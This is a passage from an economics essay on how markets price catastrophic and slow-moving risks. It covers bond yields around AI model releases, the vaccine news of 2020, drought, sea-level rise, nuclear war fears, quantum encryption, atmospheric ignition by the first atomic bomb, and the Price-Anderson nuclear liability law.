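AI also affects bond yields for reasons unrelated to extinction or abundance. AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which pushes rates up because more borrowers are competing for the same savings. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade to bond sales by AI companies and governments. Companies borrow for data centres because they expect them to make money, as they would in an ordinary technology boom.

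### Bond yields around 30 AI releases

Interest rates depend on too many things for their level to reveal the effect of AI. An event study partly avoids this problem by comparing yields around dated AI news with yields at other times. For *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) collected the dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

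Bond yields fell around the release dates of AI models, though they should rise if AI progress makes investors expect extinction or abundance sooner. At some maturities the average fall was more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points), and yields stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Inflation-protected bonds followed the same pattern as ordinary ones. The decline usually began two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

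Andrews and Farboodi then asked whether the releases brought good or bad news about the speed of AI progress, using a Metaculus question about when the first general AI will arrive. The median forecast moved to an earlier date around the time of 17 of the releases and to a later date around the time of 13. The yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought good news.

Thirty dates are few, and bond yields move for many reasons, so the researchers used three tests to see whether chance could explain the result. The first replaces the real dates with random ones from the same years, 5,000 times over, and counts how often the random dates produce an equally large change. The second keeps the release dates and slides the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The third checks whether yields fell most around the releases that moved the Metaculus forecast most.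 The table gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no connection with yields, after allowing for the number of different bonds they tested:

| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All releases, shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Good news, random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
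| Good news, shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Bad news, random dates | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| Size of forecast change | 0.3% | 44.1% |

There is strong evidence that yields fell in the three weeks on either side of good news, but weaker evidence that the fall lasted, partly because more unrelated news arrives in a longer window. The windows also overlap, especially in 2025, which had 16 of the 30 dates. The pattern held when the researchers removed any single release, including one that came days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and when they accounted for economic surprises and stock market volatility. When they removed certain pairs or trios of releases, yields still fell, but chance could explain the result.

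In a simple model with γ = 2, the average release lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points, or some combination of the two. Over 30 releases, these figures add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points.

The second total is hard to believe. For a yearly chance to fall by 2.9 points, it must have started at 2.9 percent or higher, or at least about 26 percent per decade. Yet Chow and colleagues had concluded from the low interest rates at the start of this period that investors expected no such risk. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the magnitudes surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible.

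They also tested whether extreme outcomes could fully explain the fall in yields. An ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond that mature on the same day would both become worthless after extinction and pointless under unlimited abundance. A change in the chance of either event should therefore alter both prices in the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. Around AI releases, the ratio changed for bonds with maturities of nine years or more, with ordinary bonds gaining more. At least part of the fall in yields must have another cause, perhaps lower expected inflation.

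This research has led to opposite conclusions. An earlier version covered only releases from 2023 and 2024 and found the same fall in yields. Marginal Revolution's blog post of the same title, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), answered "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take the possibility seriously, since news about AI moves the prices of bonds with no direct connection to it. Their conclusion is reasonable if it means that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy, but it doesn't show that investors expect a catastrophe.

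### Why might good news about AI lower yields?

Several economists have proposed explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect AI to raise growth. One explanation comes from a model by Caleb Maresca, in which AI makes shareholders richer while the people who hold safe bonds expect lower wages and so save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports his main result, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

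Chow and colleagues had already replied to this objection in 2023, arguing that asset prices reflect the wishes of whoever has the most wealth, so if a small group became extremely rich, its members' reluctance to save would still push rates up. The disagreement is about who sets the price of a safe bond. The predicted rates also depend heavily on the details of the model. In an earlier model by the same economist, households compete to own capital before AI arrives, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent (Maresca 2025, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*).

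Ricardo Caballero offers a different explanation, based on inequality, that doesn't require anyone to expect lower wages. Rich households save a larger share of their income than others. If AI makes them richer, they save more and put some of that money into government bonds, which lowers yields.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron favour a third explanation, that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer. If they are right, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around AI releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price.

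Investors may also fear an AI disaster that people would survive, which raises bond prices and so lowers yields, the opposite of the effect of fearing extinction. Without discounting, a 10 percent chance of extinction lowers the value of a bond that will pay $100 to $90. A 10 percent chance of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption raises it to $130 if γ = 2, because each dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved. Falling yields could therefore mean that AI progress makes investors more worried about poverty rather than extinction.

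None of these explanations accounts for why yields fell on good news but didn't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't actually bad. On a second Metaculus question, about whether AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 good releases and 0.5 points around the 13 supposedly bad ones.

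Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) compares closed models, which people can use only through the company that owns them, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. One possible reason is that open models spread the gains from AI more widely, so more people expect to be richer and save less. Another is that nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, which might raise the chance of extinction. Both would raise yields, but they have opposite implications for whether to fund open models. The contrast may be less firm than it looks. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, yields still fell on good news, though the evidence was weaker.

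### What share prices and AI spending show

Share prices are a worse guide to the risk of extinction than bond yields, because they depend mostly on the futures in which AI goes well. If a share would be worth $100 were humanity certain to survive, a 2 percent chance of extinction before the share pays anything lowers its value to $98, and a small rise in expected profits could easily offset that drop.

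Even optimism about growth can lower share prices. In a standard formula, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate of dividends. With a dividend of $1, an interest rate of 5 percent and growth of 2 percent, it is worth $33. Now suppose AI adds one point of growth everywhere. If γ is 2, the interest rate rises by two points and the share falls to $25. If γ is 0.5, the interest rate rises by half a point and the share rises to $40. (For simplicity, the example ignores the extra return that investors demand for holding risky shares.)

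Even if AI becomes more valuable to the world, the gains may not go to shareholders of listed companies. Chow and colleagues point out that a private company might develop the technology first, a government might nationalise it, or the developer might have promised to give away exceptional profits. This may help explain why Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to AI releases in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. They also found no clear response in the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA.

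Spending on AI is stronger evidence that companies expect profits. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, who argue that the big technology firms' investment, together with industry forecasts, implies high but very uncertain expectations of economic growth. But the spending is weak evidence that companies think AI is safe. Suppose a company can build a data centre for $10 billion and expects to earn $13 billion from it if humanity survives. A 5 percent chance of extinction lowers the expected earnings to $12.35 billion, so the company still builds. It would stop only if the chance were above about 23 percent. And if it believes extinction is equally likely whether or not it builds, even a higher risk doesn't affect its choice between this project and another that pays off at the same time.

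### Should people who fear AI bet against the market?

In 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who fear an AI catastrophe to buy put options, which pay their owners if prices fall below a set level. He argued that people who expect disaster should be willing to bet on it, and that if they won't, others have reason to doubt how firmly they believe it.

Critics gave two main replies. The first was that nobody would be around to enjoy the winnings after extinction. The second was that AI shares may rise sharply before the catastrophe, because the systems that become dangerous will first be extremely profitable. Someone who bet against the shares could lose everything years before being proved right. Cowen answered that most bad scenarios have earlier stages, such as serious accidents, in which share prices would fall while people could still spend the money.

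His answer depends on how many scenarios have such a stage and how soon the danger is. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and an investor can pay $2 for a one-year option that pays out if the index falls below 80. She sees a 10 percent chance that an AI catastrophe begins this year. In a fraction w of these cases, the index first falls to 40 and the option pays $40. Her expected payoff is 0.10 × w × $40, or $4w, so the option is worth buying if w is more than half.

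If she puts the danger at 1 percent a year, the expected payment is at most 40 cents. Even if a dollar were worth four times as much to her during a crash, the option would be worth at most $1.60, less than its price. It would also pay nothing if the index doubled and then fell back to 100. Someone can therefore believe the risk is 1 percent a year, or about 10 percent over a decade, and sensibly refuse Cowen's bet. The challenge is much more effective against people who expect a gradual catastrophe within a year or two.

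In 2023, Chow and colleagues proposed a different bet, selling government bonds short to profit if interest rates rose. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written publicly that he was or had been betting against 30-year bonds. Shorting bonds avoids the problem of soaring AI shares, since good and bad outcomes should both raise rates. But it pays only if other investors change their minds in time, which they might never do if AI killed everyone overnight.

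In fact, rates rose. The price of a fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds falls by about 20 percent for each percentage point that real rates rise, so an increase of 1.35 points would have lowered it by roughly a quarter. Someone who had sold the fund short would have gained about that much, minus the interest and inflation payments she owed. If ING is right about the causes, most of her gain would have come from deficits and other factors unrelated to AI, so it would be weak evidence that she was right about the technology.

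Borrowing can benefit someone who expects a catastrophe even if no one else comes to agree. Chow and colleagues imagine a person who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction next year. If she borrows $10 at no interest, she expects to repay $5 on average, and she would gain from borrowing at any rate below 100 percent. She could spend the money on AI safety research while it might still help. In practice, few people can borrow large sums at close to the government's rate, and she would still owe the money if the world survived.

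For many people who worry about AI, buying AI shares makes more sense than betting against them. Chen's model, described earlier, treats the shares as insurance for a household that AI might make poorer. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI halves the household's consumption. AI shares would then pay $300, and otherwise they pay $100. With γ = 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to the household in the bad case, so it values the shares at

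0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 4 × 300 = 210

A safe bond that always pays $100 is worth $130 to the same household. The shares pay only 20 percent more than the bond on average, but the household values them about 60 percent more. If the household thought the bad case was twice as likely, the shares would be worth $320 to it and the bond $160. In this example, growing fear of AI would raise the price of AI shares. A foundation that expects to need more money when AI is most dangerous can hold the shares for a related reason, the mission hedging described earlier.

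The insurance is incomplete if private companies earn most of the profits, and it is worthless against extinction. Andrews and Farboodi's results also don't clearly support Chen's mechanism. Bond prices rose around AI releases, as the mechanism implies, but NVIDIA's shares showed no clear response. Still, the model is a reason not to treat high AI share prices as a sign that investors feel safe. If enough households bought the shares as insurance, their purchases would make it cheaper for AI companies to raise money and would increase investment in the technology they feared.

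## Pricing of slow threats that innovation may counter

An asset can keep most of its value under a well-known threat if investors expect someone to invent a countermeasure in time. A countermeasure is an innovation that removes or reduces a threat, as a vaccine does for a disease. Prices may stay steady because investors think a countermeasure is likely, or because they haven't thought about the danger. The difference matters a great deal to someone deciding what to fund.

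### How an expected countermeasure holds up a price

Suppose a threat would permanently destroy a share L of an asset's income, and the damage arrives at a rate of λ a year. A countermeasure that would end the threat arrives at a rate of κ a year. Let r be the discount rate minus the growth rate of the asset's income, and let D be the fraction by which the threat lowers the asset's price.

Someone who buys at this discount gets an extra income of r · D a year. In return she risks the damage, which would increase the discount from D to L, and she gains D if the countermeasure comes first. The price is fair when these balance:

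r · D = λ · (L − D) − κ · D

Rearranged, this gives

D = L · λ / (λ + κ + r)

If L is 50 percent, λ is 2 percent and r is 4 percent, the price falls by 16.7 percent when nobody expects a countermeasure. If κ is 8 percent, it falls by only 7.1 percent. The chance that the damage ever happens has dropped from certainty to 2/(2 + 8), or 20 percent. Other beliefs give these falls in price:

| Yearly chance of damage | No countermeasure | κ = 2% | κ = 8% | κ = 20% |
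|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67% | 7.1% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| 4% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 12.5% | 7.1% |

The price falls by 7.1 percent in every row, so we can't tell from the price alone whether investors see a serious danger and expect a defence fairly soon, or expect no defence and underestimate the danger by two-thirds.

Price changes are more informative. If investors are counting on a countermeasure, good news about it should raise the price. In the example with κ at 8 percent, the price would rise by 7.7 percent if the countermeasure arrived and fall by 10.3 percent if investors lost all hope of it. If investors are ignoring the threat, public information about it should predict poor returns later, once the damage starts to reduce profits.

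### Vaccines and share prices in 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic provides the clearest test of whether investors respond to a countermeasure. In *Vaccine Progress, Stock Prices, and the Value of Ending the Pandemic*, Acharya, Johnson and colleagues (2024) estimated, for each day from January to October 2020, how long it would take to deploy a vaccine widely. They followed every candidate through its trials, assigned it a chance of passing each remaining stage, adjusted those chances for news, and ran 50,000 simulations of the candidates' progress for each day. They compared daily changes in this forecast with American share prices, excluding 28 days on which other news had moved the market sharply.

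When the expected wait fell by a year, share prices rose by about 5 percent over two days. A result this strong would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. The first-day response was 1.2 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. Over about a week the response reached 6.8 percent, so investors seem to have taken several days to absorb the news. Other ways of building the forecast gave two-day responses between 4.3 and 6.5 percent.

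The industries that had lost most when the virus arrived generally gained most from vaccine progress. A one-year cut in the forecast wait for a vaccine raised oil shares by about 16 percent and bank shares by 8 percent, but utility shares by only 1.5 percent. This pattern makes it more likely that the forecast captured beliefs about the pandemic, although coal shares, which had also fallen heavily, did not gain.

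In the researchers' model, a 5 percent response implies that ending the pandemic was worth about 5 percent of total wealth for each year it was expected to last. Ending it was therefore worth 15 percent in early March 2020, when their forecast was about three years, and 5 percent in late April. The April figure may be too low, because at the end of that month the median superforecaster expected to wait 1.9 years for a vaccine, which would make it 9 or 10 percent. The model also measures wellbeing only by consumption, so it leaves out grief, illness and loneliness.

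Investors can therefore price a countermeasure when the threat is widely reported and the defence is a year or two away. They have less reason to follow slower threats.

### Drought and food companies

In *Climate risks and market efficiency*, Hong, Li and Xu (2019) tested whether the share prices of food companies in 31 countries neglected a slow threat, worsening drought. For each year from 1985 to 2014, they ranked the countries by their long-term trend in drought, using records going back to the early 1900s. Any investor could have made the same ranking at the time.

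Over the next three years, food companies' yearly profits fell by 0.46 percent of assets in the countries with the worst trends and rose by 0.61 percent in those with the best. If share prices had already reflected this, both groups should have earned similar returns afterwards. Instead, food shares returned 0.33 percent a month above a safe investment in the worst group and 0.89 percent in the best. The gap of 0.56 percentage points a month is about 7 percent a year, which suggests that investors noticed the droughts only when profits changed.

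A gap this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time, and there are other reasons for caution. In comments on the study, Wang notes that 31 countries is a small sample and that the drought rankings hardly change from year to year. The study therefore mostly compares the same few countries over thirty years, and something else about those countries could explain the gap. Hong and colleagues found no significant pattern in other industries, which makes a general national cause less likely, but they too are cautious about the result.

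*Climate Change Risk and Agriculture-Related Stocks* (2019) found that trends in a different climate index also predicted the profits of agriculture-related companies. This supports the first step of the argument, that climate trends affect profits, but doesn't by itself show that investors overlook the trends.

### Homes that the sea may flood

Sea-level rise is slower still. A home that the sea will certainly destroy in 100 years should sell for about 7 percent less than a safe one if r is 2.6 percent, and about 2 percent less if r is 4 percent. So even a correct price would include only a small discount, and exposed homes are also closer to the beach, which buyers like.

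To separate the two, Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis (2017), in *Disaster on the Horizon*, compared homes that sold in the same month and postcode, with the same number of bedrooms and at almost the same elevation and distance from the coast. Their data cover more than 460,000 American sales between 2007 and 2016. Homes that would flood if the sea rose six feet sold for 6.6 percent less than similar homes that would not. The discount was 14.7 percent for homes that would flood after a one-foot rise and 4.4 percent for those that would flood only after six feet. Rents showed no discount, as we would expect if the homes were equally pleasant to live in now and buyers were worried about the future.

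Murfin and Spiegel (2020), however, in *Is the Risk of Sea Level Rise Capitalized in Residential Real Estate?*, found little or no price discount for homes that will flood sooner. They compared homes that are equally high and equally far from the sea today, but on land that is slowly sinking in some places and rising in others. Their estimates are precise enough to make a large discount unlikely. This comparison better separates flood risk from the appeal of living near the beach. But it relies on buyers knowing how fast the land is sinking, and they may know only that a street is low.

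Prices may also be a poor measure while sellers refuse to accept bad news. In *Neglected No More*, Keys and Mulder (2020) found that the number of home sales in the most exposed parts of coastal Florida fell by 16 to 20 percent relative to safer areas between 2013 and 2018, while prices kept pace with those in safer areas. Prices then fell by about 5 percent. Keys (2025) explains that sellers kept asking as much as sellers of safer homes nearby, so their homes took longer to sell. By 2019, buyers wanted a discount of 6.7 percent. A study that looked only at prices and ended in 2017 would have missed most of this.

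*Sea Level Rise and Effects on House Prices* (Phan and Weitzel, 2025) also finds that American homes facing earlier or deeper flooding sell for less. *Sea level rise impacts on residential real estate value in Hawaiʻi* (Khan, Tarui and colleagues, 2025) finds that homes exposed to a three-foot rise gained 0.8 percent less value a year than others between 2000 and 2022, which adds up to about 16 percent over the period. Fully informed buyers would also lower their offers as the flood came closer, but in the example above, with r at 2.6 percent, this would reduce the price by only about 6 percent over 22 years. The rest of the gap looks more like buyers gradually learning about the risk.

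Lee and Zheng (2023), in *Does Market Price Sea Level Rise Risk?*, argue that the small discounts partly reflect faith in sea walls and climate policy. They studied the minor floods that high tides now bring to coastal streets on sunny days. One more day of flooding in a year lowered local home prices by 0.08 percent, about a third of what its effect on rents would justify. Floods also increased the share of people who said that the president should do more about global warming, and prices did not respond at all in states where people felt most strongly that government should act. However, people may want the government to act without expecting it to succeed, and only an expectation of success should support prices.

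Bernstein and colleagues' results fit inattention better. Landlords and buyers of second homes paid about 10 percent less for exposed homes, while people buying a home to live in paid about the same as for safe ones. A future sea wall would protect both kinds of home equally, so expecting one can't explain the difference. In the counties where residents worried most about climate change, people buying a home to live in did pay 8.5 percent less for exposed homes. In *Does Climate Change Affect Real Estate Prices?*, Baldauf, Garlappi and Yannelis (2020) model a related explanation for such local differences, in which people disagree about climate change and like to live near others who share their views.

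### Share prices when nuclear war seemed close

On the evening of October 22, 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. The next day American shares fell by 2.63 percent. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) notes that they had fallen further on some days that May and June, when no war threatened. Canadian shares had eleven worse days in the early 1960s, and Mexican shares rose. The paper does find that uncertainty in the American market made the worst 1 percent of days worse in all three countries, but that result depends on very few observations.

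Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, compared companies' share prices for signs that investors feared war. Both military planners and the public expected Soviet missiles to hit the biggest cities first. On October 23, shares of companies with headquarters in the ten largest urban areas fell by 0.73 percentage points more than others, and the gap narrowed as the crisis passed. When Finer assigned companies to cities at random, he rarely found a gap as large. This is good evidence that some investors considered which companies a war would destroy.

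It is harder to say whether investors thought nuclear war likely enough. Finer estimates from surveys and the history of earlier crises that people saw roughly a 9 percent chance of such a crisis ending in nuclear war. A 9 percent chance of losing half of everything is an expected loss of 4.5 percent, well above the actual fall, though prices may already have included some of the danger. His full model allows for this, but it can match the market only if γ is 2 or less, while similar models of share prices usually need values between 3 and 6. Either investors underreacted, or they minded risk less than economists assume, or the surveys are a poor guide to what they believed.

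The last possibility deserves some weight because the surveys conflict. Finer cites polls from tense periods of the Cold War in which almost half of Americans thought a world war likely within five years. Burdekin and Siklos cite polls suggesting people considered the danger very low, with a figure of 5 percent in February 1963.

Market underreaction would not be unusual. French and Polish share indices fell by less than 25 percent from their peaks when Nazi Germany was about to destroy both states. During the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, people who expected nuclear war had little reason to sell shares short. Burdekin and Siklos note that they might not have survived to collect their profits.

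### Did fear of nuclear war reduce saving?

Fear of war could affect how much people save even if it doesn't move share prices. The economist Joel Slemrod tested this in several ways in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982). He found that Americans saved much less in years when the threat seemed greater, but he did not consider the tests conclusive. The published version, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986), measures the threat partly by the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close a group of atomic scientists thinks humanity is to catastrophe.

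In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, Slemrod (1990) compared 19 rich countries in the early 1980s. The private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 points higher. If only those additional people had saved less, each would have had to cut their saving by an amount equal to 41 percent of an average income. That is hard to believe, so either the fear must have affected many other people too, or the more fearful countries saved less for other reasons.

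Evidence from individuals avoids some of that problem. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after the researchers allowed for many economic and psychological differences. This effect is in the same direction as in the studies of Huntington's disease and AIDS treatment described earlier. But Americans saved a smaller share of their income as the 1990s went on, even though their fear of nuclear war had faded after the Cold War. The stock market boom may have outweighed the effect, but this suggests that fear of war is at most one of several influences on saving. The size of Slemrod's estimates is therefore much more doubtful than their direction.

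### Quantum computers and encryption

Encryption faces a slow threat that already has a countermeasure. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the methods that protect most online payments and messages. Nobody could build such a machine at the time, so cryptographers had decades to prepare. In 2024, the US standards agency, NIST, published replacements, including ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

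A standard protects only those who adopt it, so κ should describe how soon companies switch. Switching before anyone has a quantum computer that can break the old encryption may still be too late for some secrets, because spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later.

A countermeasure can also turn out weaker than people hoped. In April 2024, four months before NIST published these standards, Yilei Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* described a fast quantum attack on some lattice problems. The attack did not cover the versions used in ML-KEM, and other researchers found an error about eight days later, but until then cryptographers had reason to trust lattice-based cryptography less.

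The formula can allow for an imperfect countermeasure. If D₁ is the discount that remains after the countermeasure arrives, then

D = (λ · L + κ · D₁) / (λ + κ + r)

If the defence in the earlier example cut the yearly chance of damage from 2 to 0.5 percent instead of to zero, D₁ would be 5.6 percent and D would rise from 7.1 to 10.3 percent. Investors who learned that the defence was only partial would lower the price by about 3.4 percent, although the original threat had not changed.

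To detect such an effect after news of an attack, a researcher would need to compare companies that differ mainly in how much they depend on encryption, much as the sea-level studies compare similar homes with different exposure to rising seas. A few days of prices aren't enough, because prices move for many other reasons.

### What a calm price leaves out

Investors who recognise a slow threat may be unable to profit from it, in which case their knowledge has little effect on the price. If a trader knows that a share is 7 percent too expensive but others will take ten years to notice, betting against it would earn her about 0.7 percent a year, and she would lose money if borrowing the share cost 1 percent a year. Hong and colleagues think high trading costs help to explain why the mispricing of food companies, most of them small or medium-sized, could last. Betting against a single house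 is even harder, because worried buyers can only stay away, which leaves the house to somebody less worried. Bernstein and colleagues found little sign of a discount even among landlords and second-home buyers when local markets were unusually active, probably because when there are many bidders, at least one is likely to ignore the risk.

The comparisons in these studies also fail for extinction. They rely on a safer group, such as homes that stay dry or companies far from the likely targets, but extinction would make every asset worthless. With λ at 0.1 percent a year, r at 4 percent and no countermeasure, the formula gives a 2.4 percent fall in the price of every asset that pays an income indefinitely. Nobody could distinguish that fall from ordinary market movements, and, as with bond yields and AI, nobody could collect on a correct bet afterwards.

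A post on Econlib (2017) argues that small market reactions to the risk of apocalypse should therefore not reassure anyone. Small risks add up, as in the repeated gambles described earlier. If each crisis carried a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, 69 crises would bring the total chance to 50 percent, even though each one might barely move share prices.

Even a perfectly accurate price would not justify investing in the source of a threat, because the price reflects the current danger, which the investment may increase. Suppose exposed assets are worth $10 trillion and a new project would double λ from 2 to 4 percent. With κ at 8 percent, the discount would rise from 7.1 to 12.5 percent, and the owners would lose about $580 billion. The company behind the project would bear only the losses on assets it owned. The price would not include harm to people who own no assets.

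If prices stay steady because investors expect a countermeasure, they depend on someone funding it. If funders took steady prices as a sign that they could stop, κ might fall from 8 percent to zero, and the discount would rise from 7.1 to 16.7 percent. Share prices rose on vaccine news in 2020 while governments and companies were spending billions of dollars on vaccines, and that rise would have been a very bad reason to cancel the trials.

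## Nuclear technology: what was built, what was abandoned and what it cost

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley, California, to plan the first atomic bomb. Edward Teller warned that the explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, much as hydrogen nuclei do in the Sun. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the world and kill everyone.

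### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Compton's recollection that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance. Further calculations soon convinced the group that a bomb could not start the reaction. But according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists relied on theory when they tested the first bomb in July 1945.

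The best-known written analysis dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Its authors, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The result was a number they called the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

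The reaction could spread only if the factor fell below 1. When the three scientists were unsure, they assumed the more dangerous case. For example, they supposed that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided hard enough, and that every fusion released as much energy as possible.

The smallest safety factor, the ratio of the energy the air lost to the energy it gained, was only about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees. At lower temperatures, the air lost energy thousands of times faster than it gained it, and a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees. Heating enough air to the dangerous temperature would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

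The report still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. It also left open a remote possibility that the air could burn in some way the analysis did not cover. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions, without telling some of the physicists what the results were for. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the report had assumed.

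In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975) describes a later check by the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which he directed. His colleagues simulated a 375-megaton explosion, more than seven times the largest ever set off, and again assumed that nitrogen fuses far more readily than it does. The reaction died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the bomb's energy.

The best-known estimate of the risk is probably meaningless. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that no probability can be derived from the 1946 analysis. Bethe,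 who led the bomb project's theoretical work, told Kent through an intermediary that the number was "far, far too large" and that Compton had probably made it up.

Compton apparently thought the highest risk he could accept was about three in a million. This limit is roughly 16,000 times stricter than the 4.9 percent cutoff of Jones's planner with γ = 2, even though Compton was fighting a world war and Jones's planner only wants faster growth. Kent considers even Compton's limit far too lax. Writing about particle colliders, he argues that the risk of extinction would have to be no higher than about one in a million billion a year to be consistent with ordinary radiation safety rules, even if future generations count for nothing.

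Ord doubts that the scientists handled the danger well. Wartime secrecy prevented outsiders from checking the calculations, and the people who made them wanted the bomb to work. In 1954, American scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. If there was a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake in the ignition calculation, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that the bomb would ignite the air given such a mistake, the risk would have been 1 in 100,000, about three times Compton's limit.

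However, a threefold error like the one in 1954 would have made no difference, because the first bomb fell short of the dangerous temperature by a factor of at least 10,000. Ord's suggestions that a second team could have repeated the analysis independently and a third could have argued against going ahead are still sensible. Either would have been cheap for a project that spent about $1.8 billion in its last three years.

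### Who would insure a reactor?

Insurers would not fully cover the worst accident at a civil nuclear power station, even though it would be far smaller than the end of the world. In 1957, a US government study put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Insurers were willing to cover only about $60 million per plant. Electricity companies did not want to build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them.

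Congress solved the companies' problem that year with the Price-Anderson Act. The act added $500 million of government cover, which brought the total to $560 million, and capped liability for an accident at that amount, about 8 percent of the worst-case damage. The law was supposed to last ten years, as the free-market blog MasterResource notes, but Congress has kept renewing it and in 2024 extended it to the end of 2065.

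Today the nuclear industry provides the money, as Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains. Each site has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. In billions of dollars, the cover is

0.5 + 95 × 0.158 ≈ 15.5

and a possible 5 percent surcharge on the owners' payments raises the limit to about $16.3 billion. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything above the limit.

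In return, victims of a severe release of radiation can claim without proving that anyone was careless, because owners have to give up most of their legal defences. The largest payout by far, about $71 million, followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. But the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan has done more than $90 billion of damage. The liability limit for a similar American accident, involving three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion.

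Critics call the limit a subsidy. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing for the Cato Institute, includes it among the industry's implicit subsidies, which he thinks total tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The economist Geoffrey Rothwell, quoted in Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, replies that the government has paid the industry nothing directly under the act. He adds that victims are better protected than under ordinary liability, where a company with too little insurance goes bankrupt.

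Both can be right because they make different comparisons. The Congressional Budget Office defines the subsidy as the difference between the price of full insurance and the price of insurance up to the limit, and estimates that it is probably less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new reactor. By contrast, Grist reports a federal Energy Information Administration estimate of $30 million per reactor per year, in 1991 dollars.

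The size of the subsidy depends mostly on the probability of a kind of accident that has hardly ever happened. Suppose a very bad accident would do $500 billion of damage, about $484 billion of it above the limit. The expected cost of the uninsured part is then $4.8 million a year per reactor if the yearly chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000, and $48 million if it is 1 in 10,000.

The Congressional Research Service concludes that the liability limit was crucial in establishing commercial nuclear power, and the industry still considers it necessary for new reactors. This fits the earlier example of medical implants, where suppliers withdrew because of liability and Congress later protected them. In both cases, the law affected investment by changing who would pay for the harm. Price-Anderson may also improve safety somewhat, because an accident at one reactor can cost every owner money,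 which gives owners a reason to care how others run their reactors.

### What happened when countries gave up reactors?

After the Fukushima accident, Germany quickly closed eight of its 17 reactors, and Japan gradually shut down all of its reactors. Because these closures followed an accident rather than a change in electricity demand, economists have used them as natural experiments.

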